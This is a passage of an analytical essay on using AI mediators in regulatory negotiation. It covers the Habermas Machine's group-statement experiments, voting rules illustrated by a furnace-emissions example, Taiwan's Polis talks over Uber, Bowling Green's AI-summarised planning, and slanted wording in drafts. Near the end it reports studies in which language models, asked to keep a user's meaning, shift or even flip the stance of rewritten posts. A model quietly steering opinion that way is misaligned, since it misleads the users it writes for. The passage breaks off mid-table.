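Nobody appears to have published a trial of an AI mediator in a real regulatory negotiation. The closest work with professional negotiators is *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* (2024), which found that GPT-4 could write case summaries comparable to experts' and that many humanitarian negotiators already used tools like ChatGPT in their daily work. It also raised the concern that a model may miss the emotional and human side of a negotiation. The study asked negotiators for their views on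 the summaries but did not use a model in any talks.

The jersey sellers had good reason to be honest about their priorities, because their bonus depended on the points they had entered. Company negotiators would be more guarded, and some parties would misstate their interests to get a better deal. The AI mediator's advantage in finding trades would probably shrink if the answers it received were guarded or false. A model might still find issues to trade that nobody had considered, as long as the parties would say which of two packages they preferred.

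The sellers also spoke only for themselves. A union negotiator who calms down after a tactful message from the mediator still has to face members who never saw it, so the results on emotion are less useful for rulemaking than they look. The finding about steering may carry over better, since repeating a number can influence a committee member too. However, experienced negotiators with their own engineers should be harder to sway than three strangers with five minutes to talk.

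Repeated dealings between the parties could make mediation harder or easier. The manufacturer and the union will bargain over wages next year, so one may make a concession on the furnace in return for something that isn't on the mediator's list of issues. A company may also refuse a good deal at one plant because it would have to offer the same terms at six others. A model given only the current dispute will misinterpret both decisions. But people who expect to meet again have more to lose from being caught in a lie, so organisations might be more candid with each other than the strangers in these experiments.

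An agency could start testing this without putting a rule at risk. During convening, a human convener and a model could separately interview the same parties and each write a report on every party's priorities. Each party would then mark the errors in the two reports about it before anyone else saw them.

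## Drafting a statement that opposed parties can accept

After a mediator finds a promising trade, someone has to put it into words that every party will accept. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the best-known AI system for this kind of drafting, the Habermas Machine. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who held that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The system writes a group statement, a text that expresses what the group's members can jointly endorse. Its tests involved members of the public discussing political questions, so they are only a starting point for regulatory drafting.

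### How the Habermas Machine works

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants usually worked in groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person spent five minutes privately writing an opinion, which averaged 65 words. A language model turned the group's opinions into 16 candidate statements. A second, smaller model used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates, and the system combined the predicted rankings to choose a winner. The system repeated this simulated election several times, and the participants then ranked the winning statements.

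Participants then wrote private critiques of the top-ranked statement. The system used these critiques, the original opinions and the top-ranked statement to write revised statements, which the group also ranked. Finally, everyone chose between the top-ranked initial statement and the top-ranked revised one. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

An aggregation rule turns several people's rankings or ratings into one choice. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs. Statement A beats B if more people prefer A to B than B to A, and a statement that beats every other one wins. Sometimes no statement does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then looks at chains of victories, scores each chain by its weakest victory, and picks the statement with the strongest chains against its rivals. Tessler and colleagues chose this method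 because near-identical statements don't split the vote, which is useful when one model writes all the candidates.

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version that had no critiques and combined predicted ratings instead of rankings. People preferred the system's best statement to the best opinion from another group member 65 percent of the time. When a group began divided, the system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with in 41 percent of rounds. When the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the drafting, those members rated their agreement about half a point lower on a seven-point scale, which suggests that the statements reflected what people had written and weren't just generally agreeable.

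In one published example of such a compromise, one participant wanted lower speed limits to reduce pollution and road deaths, while two others were broadly content with the current limits. The statement kept the limits and called for stricter enforcement near places such as schools. In place of lower limits, it proposed educating people about speed, fuel use and pollution. A citizen might accept that substitute, but a union that asked for a lower fume limit would be unlikely to accept education about fumes instead.

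### What the 2024 experiments found

The comparison with human mediators involved 439 of the participants, in 75 groups of six. One randomly chosen member of each group acted as mediator, and received some training and the promise of a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. The AI's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length. Nobody wrote critiques, so the experiment compared only first drafts and doesn't show how the system would compare with a professional mediator who can revise after hearing objections.

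A separate panel of 155 raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, so the article's opening summary overstates the results when it lists "perceived fairness" among the AI's advantages. The raters did think the AI's statements were less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion.

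The critiques helped. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the initial one between 64 and 68 percent of the time. To check whether they preferred it merely because it came later and they had put more work into it, the researchers compared revisions that used the critiques with revisions that ignored them. Groups ranked the revisions that used the critiques higher.

Participants' own opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a 4–1 split scores 60 and unanimity scores 100. The score rose by about 8 points on average. One person switching sides in a group of five changes the score by 40, so the average rise equals one switch in every five discussions. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions didn't converge. An exploratory analysis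 found similar convergence when the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come more from this style of mediation than from the AI.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the UK population on characteristics such as age, ethnicity and region. They discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions, and agreement again increased. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, while opinions on Brexit didn't change. The assembly heard no expert testimony, which a committee arguing over furnace monitors would almost certainly need.

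The original team ran the assembly as a replication. The main follow-up studies from 2025 and 2026 changed the voting rule or replaced participants with models, and they don't repeat the comparison with human mediators. Parisi and colleagues found no significant increase in agreement in their charity experiments, but their facilitators joined a live chat instead of drafting a statement, so their result doesn't directly conflict with the original team's.

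### The weight given to minorities

About 77 percent of the discussions in the main experiments began with a disagreement. Tessler and colleagues used software that represents text as a list of numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line between "no, I disagree" and "yes, I agree". They then estimated how much the minority's opinions had influenced each statement's position. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and their opinions also had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques.

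This is good evidence that critiques help a minority, but only on the yes-or-no question. A statement can lean towards the union's side and still omit the job guarantee that the union cares about most. The figures are also averages, so the minority in a particular group may not benefit. Participants' own views moved towards the majority more often than away from it, with the majority growing in 29 to 32 percent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 percent.

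### How the aggregation rule changes the result

Suppose five parties to the furnace rule rate three clauses from 1 to 10. Clause A sets a limit of 60 from year five and lets companies measure their own emissions. Clause B sets a limit of 40 from year four, with independent monitoring. Clause C reads, "Plants shall reduce emissions as far as practicable within a reasonable time."

| | Clause A | Clause B | Clause C |
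|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Small foundries | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Equipment supplier | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Union | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Environmental group | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Average | 6.0 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Lowest rating | 1 | 5 | 6 |

A wins under the Schulze method because three of the five parties prefer it to each of the others. The union and the environmental group would block it on a committee that needs unanimity. Choosing by either the highest average or the highest minimum gives C.

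Bakker and colleagues used a formula that covers both of those rules and everything between them. If u is a party's rating, a clause's score is:

W = (average of u^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how heavily the rule penalizes inequality. At α = 0, W is the ordinary average. As α increases, low ratings count for more, and W approaches the lowest rating. At α = 1, W is the geometric mean, and A scores 4.3, B scores 5.6 and C scores 6.6. C scores highest at every α, but A falls from second place to last as α increases.

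When Bakker and colleagues tried different settings with real groups, they found no reliable difference in either average or minimum agreement. This is probably because one model had written all the candidates with compromise in mind, so every draft resembled C and the rule had little effect. The rule matters more when the drafts differ as sharply as A and B, which is likely when the parties write some of them.

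In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object that the Schulze method readily overrides a minority to satisfy a slight majority. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If people see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slim majority prefers the insulting one, the method selects the insulting one.

The proposed rule gives every coalition a veto in proportion to its size. A coalition can block a clause if the share of candidate clauses that all its members prefer to it is larger than the share of parties outside the coalition. The union and the environmental group can block A because they both prefer B and C, which are 67 percent of the candidates, and only 60 percent of the parties are outside their coalition. The three business parties prefer A to C but can't block C, because A is only 33 percent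 of the candidates and 40 percent of the parties are outside their coalition. All the parties together can block B because they all prefer C, so C is the only clause that no coalition can block.

This veto depends heavily on which drafts are on the list. Suppose someone adds a reworded copy of A that every party ranks just below the original. The union and the environmental group now prefer only half the candidates to A, so they can no longer block it. The business parties now prefer half the candidates to C, which is enough to block it, so adding one redundant draft has reversed the result. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of candidates must be broadly acceptable to the voters. In a negotiation, the parties would therefore have to agree on who can submit drafts and how many.

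Chooi and colleagues tested several rules for choosing a statement on simulated voters, with GPT-5 mini writing and ranking 100 statements on each topic. They measured how much the threshold for blocking had to rise before no coalition could block the chosen statement. On abortion, the increase was about 1 percentage point for the Schulze method, less than 0.1 points for a method based on vetoes, and 6 points for a statement chosen at random. The Schulze method therefore came close to meeting the standard, and the simulations give weaker grounds for objecting to it than the theory does.

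The results were worse when a GPT model wrote its own compromise for voters who were all conservatives. On abortion, the bar had to rise by 23 points for the model's statements when it saw only a sample of 20 statements, compared with 18 points for a random choice. Giving the model descriptions of the voters reduced the rise to 11 points. Chooi and colleagues had expected this problem because developers tune models to suit the general population. The middle ground among the parties negotiating a rule may likewise be far from the middle of public opinion, so the drafter needs to know who the parties are and what they want.

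Another approach applies a fairness rule while the model is writing. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) treats the choice of each word or word fragment as a decision, and looks for the text that gives the least satisfied participant the best outcome. In the furnace example, that goal would also favour C.

### Agreement that settles nothing

Every party prefers C to B, so no reasonable voting rule will choose B while C is on the list. But C doesn't specify how much a plant may emit or by when, so the parties' ratings depend partly on how they expect it to be interpreted. The manufacturer may give it a 7 because it expects the agency to decide that 60 is as low as practicable, while the environmental group gives it a 6 because it expects a court to decide on 30. They can't both be right, and they will resume the argument when someone tries to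 enforce the rule.

The designers recognise this risk. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) warns that optimising for endorsement in large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". It says the 2024 system wrote informative statements for small groups. But a statement can be informative about a group's views without specifying what a company has to do.

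It is also fairly easy to write something that both sides of a dispute approve of. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 Americans rated AI answers about 20 political issues. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 for approval on both sides. On school vouchers and whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, the best answers reached 0.70 on both sides. But these answers weren't group statements and didn't have to settle anything, so approving of an answer about school vouchers didn't commit anyone to a policy on them.

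Approval therefore needs to come with a separate test of whether the text decides the disputed point. One way is to give the parties a few concrete cases and ask each of them separately what the clause requires. For example, a plant that emits 55 units a day in year five complies under A but not under B. Under C, the manufacturer and the environmental group would probably give different answers, so the clause fails. A model could suggest the cases, including awkward ones such as a furnace that is shut for repairs on the day emissions are measured. The parties should answer for themselves, since they will argue about the clause later.

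The committee should run this test before it compares approval ratings, so that C is already eliminated. The choice between A and B then depends on the rule. A has a higher average than B and wins the head-to-head vote. It also survives the proportional veto, because two parties out of five can't block one of only two options. B wins under rules that give more weight to low ratings, such as picking the option with the highest minimum rating. A committee that needs unanimity should also ask every party whether it prefers the clause to its no-deal alternative. If the union and the environmental group would each refuse anything they rate below 4, only B passes.

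When no clause passes both tests, the mediator can draft a statement of what the parties agree on and what they still dispute. Tessler and colleagues describe this as one form of common ground in their later paper. A statement such as "The parties agree on independent monitoring and disagree on the limit" is less satisfying than a consensus, but the agency can see from it which decision it still has to make.

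### Representing a group with several statements

Generative social choice produces several statements, each representing part of a group, instead of one that suits everyone. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the steps. A model writes a statement and predicts how each person would rate it. The statement goes on the list, and the n/k people who support it most count as satisfied, where n is the number of people and k is the number of statements in the final list. The process then repeats with the remaining people. For a committee of 25 and a list of five statements, each statement would represent five members.

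The statements can be blunter because each has to please fewer people. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) describes a system called PROSE that instructs the model to take "a single, clear stance" rather than list several viewpoints. PROSE also requires at least eight or ten words, depending on the dataset. Clause C has 12 words and would meet either minimum, so the instruction to take a stance probably does more to prevent vagueness.

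A rule can have only one limit, so a list of statements can't replace the final text. The list would be more useful earlier, to show a convener the main camps, or later, if the talks fail and the agency wants comments on several alternatives. It wouldn't reliably protect a party that stands alone. With five statements for 25 members, a foundry owner whose objection nobody else shares isn't guaranteed a statement, because one member is too small a group.

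### Optimised agreement and reasoned agreement

Critics of the Habermas Machine argue that people can endorse a text without having reasoned their way to an agreement. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, writes that the system "reduces deliberation to optimizing language". Sætra considers deliberation a social process in which people build trust and learn why others disagree, and doesn't think private exchanges with a machine qualify. Sætra points out that the 2024 experiments didn't measure whether participants came to respect each other more, so they may have created only an "illusion of consensus". Sætra also worries that people who see the AI as neutral will question its statements less.

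Political theorists have raised related objections. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design overemphasises agreement, confines people to a private space, and limits them to producing and rating opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that another critic, Volpe, argues Habermas never said deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. The paper concludes that, in practice, participants must be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents their contributions.

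In the 2024 article, the system's designers, Tessler and colleagues, address whether agreement is a good goal. They argue that a group statement can include a range of views, and that people may endorse it as the result of a fair process even if it doesn't fully match their own opinion. In the later paper, they add that common ground can mean points people accept for the sake of the discussion without believing them. They describe the system's output as a proposal that people can criticise, change or reject. They also report that participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one. But they concede that trust and empathy between participants are largely absent from this kind of mediation.

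The reply works better for negotiators than for citizens. The manufacturer and the environmental group can accept independent monitoring for different reasons. Sætra's point about trust is harder to answer, because participants in EPA's negotiations said they had learned far more from each other than from the agency. The demand for traceability is also reasonable. If the small foundries ask for a different test method and the draft leaves it out, they should be able to see whether another party objected or the model dropped it. An agency could do this by recording which clause addresses each request or why the request was left out.

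### What carries over to organisations and binding text

In their later paper, Tessler and colleagues call the use of AI mediation to negotiate a shared text among several parties "more speculative" than its other uses. They suggest the parties might use it only for a first phase and leave the details of high-stakes agreements to existing methods. They also leave open whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real.

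The finding that critiques improve a draft is the most likely to carry over. Committees already revise text in response to objections, and a model can produce a new version in seconds. The parties' lawyers will write more precise critiques than people with only a few minutes, which should help. They will also write some critiques purely to gain an advantage, which the experiments didn't test.

The predicted rankings are less likely to work because the prediction model learned from people who ranked statements by their own opinions. A union's ranking also depends on its members, its chances in court and its next wage negotiation, all of which may be missing from its submission. A committee of 25 can avoid the problem by ranking a handful of drafts itself. If a model has to narrow down a longer list first, each party should see its predicted ranking and be able to correct it.

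Some successors would take over even more of the participants' work. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, used the Habermas Machine's data to train models to stand in for individual participants. By their definition, a model represents someone well if the process reaches an equally good outcome with the model in that person's place. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate for people, on the grounds that reading and writing take too much time. Neither approach suits the final stage of a negotiation, because a model can't commit an organisation to an agreement.

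The shift in opinions matters less in a negotiation, because representatives still answer to their members. The endorsement figures are also a poor guide, since choosing "somewhat agree" on a rating scale is a much weaker commitment than signing a text and promising not to sue over it. The average weight given to minorities matters less on a committee where every party has a veto, though it would matter if the agency wrote the rule alone from a group statement.

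The evidence fits discussions inside an organisation much better than bargaining between organisations. Before the furnace talks, the union could ask its members for opinions and critiques, and use the resulting statement to instruct its negotiator. The members would be speaking for themselves, as the people in the experiments did, and the statement wouldn't bind anyone outside the union. For larger groups, Tessler and colleagues suggest finding common ground at tables of ten, then among clusters of tables, so that participants can check the statement at each level. A union could do the same with its local branches, and workers at the old plant could check whether their fear of closure was still in the final version.

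## Public decisions that used AI-assisted deliberation

Governments have also used software to look for common ground in live disputes. The closest precedent for a regulatory negotiation is Taiwan's 2015 attempt to write rules for Uber, because the company, the taxi drivers and the transport ministry had conflicting interests at stake. Taiwan's software did not include a language model. More recent projects have used language models, but their participants were residents discussing the future of their town or country rather than organised parties arguing over a rule.

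### How Polis groups people by their votes

Taiwan used Polis, an open-source website where participants answer an open question in short statements. Others can agree, disagree or pass on each statement, but they can't reply to it. Audrey Tang, a programmer who helped run the Uber talks and later became Taiwan's digital minister, says in MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) that removing replies gives trolls much less reason to bother.

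*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), a paper by the software's makers, describes how Polis groups participants by their votes. The software builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It fills gaps with the average vote on that statement and drops anyone who has voted fewer than seven times. It then uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the two directions in which votes differ most and place participants on a flat map, with people who vote alike close together. K-means clustering divides the map into groups. Polis tries two to five groups and keeps the number that separates people best.

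These steps use only the votes. Small and colleagues write that there is "no use whatsoever of natural language processing", so Polis worked in Chinese without changes.

Polis can also rank statements by how well they do in every group. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees as (1 + the number who agreed) / (2 + the number who voted), then multiplies the groups' results together. Suppose people vote on the furnace rule, and Polis finds one group of 80, mostly from industry, and another of 20, mostly neighbours. "Plants should measure their own emissions" wins 76 votes in the first group and 2 in the second. "An independent lab should check the monitors" wins 56 and 14. Their scores are:

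Own measurements: (77/82) × (3/22) ≈ 0.13

Independent lab: (57/82) × (15/22) ≈ 0.47

The independent lab scores far higher, though only 70 people agreed with it and 78 agreed with the other statement.

A Polis vote doesn't record how much someone cares, and Small and colleagues say that Polis is poor at setting priorities. It could show that both sides accept independent monitoring, but not find a trade between a later deadline and a stricter limit. It also needs dozens of people or more, so a committee of 25 would struggle to use it. It suits the stage before the committee meets, when a convener wants to hear from the parties' members and the public.

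### Taiwan's talks with Uber and the taxi drivers

The talks were part of vTaiwan, a process for discussing digital policy. Volunteers from g0v, a group of civic-minded programmers, built it with the government after protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament in 2014. According to the magazine Shareable, they modelled it on Cornell University's RegulationRoom project. Tang later said that the existing vTaiwan process didn't work for Uber because the legitimacy of the process depended on all the domestic stakeholders turning up and agreeing on the working group.

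The organisers opened a month-long Polis conversation in July 2015. They invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, and bought Facebook advertisements to reach other people. Sources disagree about how many took part, with figures of close to 2,000 (Small and colleagues), 3,000 (Shareable) and more than 4,000 (vTaiwan's own project page). Moats and Tseng give the most precise figures in *Sorting a Public?*. They obtained the daily voting data and counted 1,737 people, 47,539 votes and 196 statements. Moderators removed about half the statements, and the final analysis covered 98 statements and 1,238 people.

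Polis divided the participants into one group that favoured Uber and another that opposed it. Both groups supported liability insurance, and nearly everyone, including taxi drivers, saw Uber's arrival as a chance to improve transport services generally. MIT Technology Review reports that seven statements won almost universal approval. One, "The government should set up a fair regulatory regime", is as vague as the furnace clause about reducing emissions "as far as practicable". Others, such as one about letting a driver work for several fleets, could be written into a rule.

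People had a lot of influence over these results. Moats and Tseng found that a moderator wrote the first ten statements and often deleted or reworded later ones. The opening question, whether UberX had to follow the same laws as taxi companies, invited a yes-or-no answer. Polis found four groups on the first day of official voting, three on the second and two on the third. The two-group split appeared slightly before the statements turned into arguments for and against Uber. Moats and Tseng suspect that showing people two distinct camps may have hardened the division, though they say their method can't prove it.

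The map was also a rough summary, since its two dimensions captured only about 28 percent of the variation in the votes. People placed close together could still disagree about a lot. The balance of opinion also changed. According to MIT Technology Review, the anti-Uber group was about twice as large as the pro-Uber group within a few days, but the pro-Uber group appears larger in Moats and Tseng's map of the final day. An official who reported the majority view in the first week would have named the group that later appeared smaller.

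The shared points set the agenda for a live-streamed meeting on 27 August 2015. Representatives of Uber, the relevant ministries, Taipei's largest taxi operator and a taxi drivers' association attended. Shareable reports that Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators, and to review its insurance with the transport minister. The drivers' association said it was willing to work with Uber's taxi service on terms both could accept. Taiwan Taxi Fleet, a taxi company, used the meeting rather than the online votes to offer better service in exchange for prices that varied with demand.

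The cabinet then made the decision. Tang said in a July 2016 interview that cabinet members used a survey of the stakeholders, the Polis results and the face-to-face discussions (Collins and Tang, 2016). In May 2016 the government ratified the points of consensus. Private cars booked through an app would be legal and wouldn't have to be yellow, but only yellow taxis could pick people up on the street. "High-end" app services could operate as long as they didn't undercut existing taxis.

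### What happened to the agreement

The conflict continued, and in the same interview Tang described three tactics the new government was using against Uber: trying to cancel its foreign investment permit, planning to sue it for tax fraud, and fining its drivers. In a separate talk, Tang said the consensus had required Uber to pay taxes, display its registration and provide proof of insurance, and that UberX "did not yet meet these promises".

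In December 2016 the cabinet backed raising the maximum fine from 150,000 to 25 million Taiwan dollars. Uber called this "a rushed decision, taken without consultation" (Fortune, 2016). In February 2017 the company announced that it would suspend its service, having run up over $10 million in fines (Fortune, *Uber Will Suspend Service in Taiwan*, 2017). It returned in April after what it described as constructive talks with the authorities (Toh, *Uber Is Back in Taiwan After a Two-Month Suspension*, 2017). It then worked through car rental companies.

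That arrangement lasted two years, until the ministry changed the rules to ban it in June 2019. AmCham Taiwan's *Uber on the Brink Again in Taiwan* (2019) describes strong pressure from a politically influential taxi industry. Uber (2019) complained that the ministry had ignored 7,000 public comments. Taxi drivers also objected when the ministry gave Uber drivers more time to take the taxi driver's exam. *Hundreds of taxis join protest extension for Uber drivers* (Shan, 2019) reports that hundreds of taxis drove slowly around the cabinet building in protest. In October, after several months of negotiation with the ministry, Uber agreed to work with the taxi industry, Taiwan News reported.

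The 2019 outcome, with licensed taxi drivers taking bookings through Uber's app, closely resembled what Uber had agreed to encourage in 2015. The deliberation may therefore have identified a workable rule four years early. But in 2015 Uber could carry on as before without a deal. Tang pointed out that the app could keep running without a local company behind it, which made each tactic weak by itself. The steel companies in the coke oven talks had no such option, because Congress had already set a limit and a deadline. Fines and a ban changed Uber's calculation, which better software for finding agreement would not have done.

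Moats and Tseng say the consensus led the ministry to revise several clauses, and MIT Technology Review credits vTaiwan with shaping the new rules. Neither compares the result with what the ministry would have written without the process. Shr and Chang (2024) come closest to evaluating the regulation's substance. Their nationally representative survey of taxi drivers found that holding ride-hailing services to taxi-like safety and licensing requirements, while allowing prices to vary, can make taxi drivers better off. This supports that type of rule but doesn't show that Polis was a good way to arrive at it.

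### A bill on online alcohol sales

vTaiwan's other case with organised opponents had a simpler ending. Taiwan's finance ministry had decided around 2011 to legalise online alcohol sales. It held talks with alcohol merchants, e-commerce companies and social groups worried about children buying drink, and by late 2015 the talks had gone nowhere. In March 2016 about 450 citizens began proposing solutions and voting on them through vTaiwan. Within weeks they recommended limiting sales to a few distributors and platforms, accepting only credit cards, and making buyers collect their orders from convenience stores.

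Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, told MIT Technology Review that "both sides were basically willing to give the opposing side what it wanted". Megill has an obvious interest in saying so, but the recommendations fit his account, since the merchants would get their online market and the social groups would get a check at the counter. The government put the suggestions into a draft bill by late April. A new administration then took office and withdrew all pending bills, and this one never became law.

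vTaiwan's project page says that 80 percent of its first 26 cases led to "some decisive government action". On that measure, a draft bill could count as a success even if parliament never voted on it. Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped to set up vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth" because the government could ignore the results.

### Bowling Green, Kentucky

Polis analyzes only votes, and Moats and Tseng thought it missed the arguments in the text, such as whether a dispute was really about safety or fairness. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) discussed adding language models to Polis. In 2025, Warren County, Kentucky, which includes Bowling Green, tried using the two together.

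The county expects to grow from about 150,000 people to 233,000 by 2050. Its government asked residents what they wanted to see over the next 25 years, and residents posted ideas and voted on them in Polis from 14 February to 17 March 2025. Sensemaker, a tool from Google's technology incubator Jigsaw, then used Google's Gemini model to sort the ideas into 12 topics and about 70 subtopics. According to a note in the published report, What Could BG Be?, AI categorised all the ideas and wrote the summary.

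The BG2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) reports that nearly 8,000 people submitted about 4,000 ideas and cast over a million votes. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* reports more than 7,700 participants and compares that to one in ten Bowling Green residents. But the site was open to the whole county and to people who only worked or spent time there, so a fairer comparison is about 5 percent of the county, which is still a lot of people for a planning exercise.

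A case study on Apolitical, a website for public servants, reports that over half the ideas won agreement from at least 80 percent of those who voted on them. Each idea received about 250 votes on average, so only around one participant in thirty voted on a typical idea. The bigger problem is that people were approving goals that weren't tied to tradeoffs. *Community Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which translates the results into the categories of the county's land-use plan, found strong support for sidewalks, bike lanes and trails, but support for bike lanes and trails was more mixed when projects needed large tax increases or took space from cars. Residents broadly wanted more affordable housing but were divided over rent regulation, mandates and taxes. A regulatory negotiation starts with tradeoffs like these, because the manufacturer and the environmental group already agree on general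 goals such as clean air.

Volunteers did most of the work of turning the results into a plan. Eight groups, totaling about 100 community leaders, reviewed the public's ideas alongside their own and wrote recommendations. A consulting team combined these into nine priorities with guidance from a steering committee. The initiative presented the plan to the county's governing court on 30 April 2026. A separate committee is helping to incorporate the results into the county's 2027 comprehensive plan, which will guide zoning and public investment.

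It is hard to tell how much the votes changed. *Community Sentiment Analysis* calls walkability one of the clearest priorities in the dataset. None of the plan's short summaries of its nine priorities mentions sidewalks or walking, although the "complete community" model it proposes may well include them. The first priority is to tell a consistent story about the region. The clearest effect so far concerns the riverfront. The county's chief executive, Doug Gorman, said redevelopment there had emerged as a priority, and the county asked the federal government for funding on that basis, though this is far from making a rule.

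The evidence of success comes from the organisers. The project team estimated that Sensemaker saved 28 days of work. In later surveys, 83 percent of participants expected a better plan, and 96 percent of local leaders said the report made it easier to represent their community. Apolitical doesn't report how many people answered. These figures suggest that people liked the process, but they don't show whether the AI's summary was accurate or whether the county would have chosen different priorities without it.

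### Conversations that led to no rule

Jigsaw then used its method nationally in We the People, which launched in September 2025 and brought together about 2,500 Americans from every congressional district. The pollster Scott Rasmussen told PBS that the organisers chose people at random and made the sample representative by age, race, party and other characteristics, so it should reflect the country much better than an open website does. Jigsaw's chief executive, Yasmin Green, told Semafor that the share who felt heard by fellow Americans rose from 40 to 68 percent after an hour. This before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the AI, because an hour of polite attention from anyone might have produced the same rise. It also doesn't measure agreement, and a union negotiator who feels heard might still vote against a deal.

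*Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (Overney, Jiang et al., 2025) presents a different approach, a system that sorts community feedback into themes and turns it into stories, which people review before the community reads them. The paper's co-authors include two staff members of a North Carolina school district, Winston-Salem/Forsyth County Schools. The stories could help the furnace company's managers understand what it is like to live downwind, but a story that blends several people's experiences would be a poor record of what any one party will accept.

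### Comparing the cases

Only the two American cases used a language model, and only the two Taiwanese cases had organised opponents. All four were advisory.

| Case | Opposed interests or mixed public | Evidence that people took part or approved | Evidence that a rule changed or lasted | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber rules, Taiwan, 2015–16 | Opposed: Uber, taxi groups and regulators, plus the public | 1,737 voters in the daily data; seven statements with almost universal approval | Government changed the rules in 2016, but the conflict lasted until at least 2019 | Independent study of the online stage, plus the makers' own paper |
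| Online alcohol sales, Taiwan, 2016 | Opposed: merchants, online platforms and social groups, then about 450 citizens | Recommendations within weeks | Draft bill, later withdrawn | Press report and Polis's co-founder |
| Bowling Green, 2025–26 | Mixed public | Nearly 8,000 participants; 83 percent of those surveyed expected a better plan | Strategic plan and a funding request; comprehensive plan still to come | Organisers' and Google's accounts |
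| We the People, United States, 2025 | Mixed public, chosen to be representative | Share who felt heard rose from 40 to 68 percent | No rule at stake | Jigsaw's account |

A regulator could collect better evidence at little cost. Before the talks, the agency would write down the rule it expects to propose and give the text to someone outside the process, such as an auditor. After the talks, the auditor could compare that text with the proposed rule and ask each party which changes it cares about. Two years after the final rule, the auditor would check whether it was still in force, who had sued and whether the companies were complying. In Taiwan, that last check would have come in 2018, when Uber was operating through rental companies, an arrangement the government would soon ban under pressure from the taxi industry.

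## Checking mediated wording for slant

An auditor who compares a rule before and after the talks will spot a changed number more easily than a slanted phrase. A draft can favour one side without containing a false sentence. In *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, Kuenzler and Schmid (2025) use the term "communication bias" for a model's systematic favouring of certain perspectives. Regulatory text contains many claims that are neither plainly true nor plainly false, and they note that the bias can occur in claims of this kind.

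### Slant in a single clause

Suppose the mediator has to draft a clause about extra time to comply with the furnace rule. A fairly even version might read, "A plant may have one more year if it shows that the cost of refitting sooner outweighs the harm from the fumes." The table shows five ways the wording can favour the manufacturer, including one that is already in this version.

| Choice | Wording | Why it helps the manufacturer |
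|---|---|---|
| Default | "A plant has one more year unless the agency shows that the harm outweighs the cost." | If nobody does anything, the plant gets the year. |
| Term | "…its compliance cost outweighs the harm from the fumes" | The rule looks like the source of the expense. Calling the harm a "pollution cost" would point at the furnace instead. |
| Order | "…the cost of refitting sooner outweighs the harm" (as in the original) | Readers meet the company's problem first. "The harm is smaller than the cost" has the same meaning in the opposite order. |
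| Hedging | "…outweighs any harm that the fumes may cause" | The harm is now doubtful, but the cost is still certain. |
| Abstraction | "A plant may have one more year where flexibility is appropriate." | The dispute over cost and harm has vanished, and nobody has to weigh the fumes. |

The default and the abstract phrase change what the rule requires. The other three would probably matter less to a court, but they could affect how people read the agency's explanation or the summary the union sends its members before they vote.

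### Models rewrite in a consistent direction

A model can introduce slant even when someone only wants help with the writing. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families on 13 contested topics. They instructed the models to turn a one-sentence argument into a social media post or improve an existing post, and to keep the user's voice and meaning. Software then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

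Gemma 3 12B, for example, moved improved posts towards "in favour" on five of six topics, including feminism and climate change, and towards "against" on atheism. The other models showed broadly similar patterns. The main analysis left out rewrites that changed sides altogether, but the researchers counted those separately. They were very lopsided:

| Topic | Usual direction of the flip | Gemma 3 12B (opposite direction) | GPT-5.6 Luna (opposite direction) |
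|---|---|---|---|
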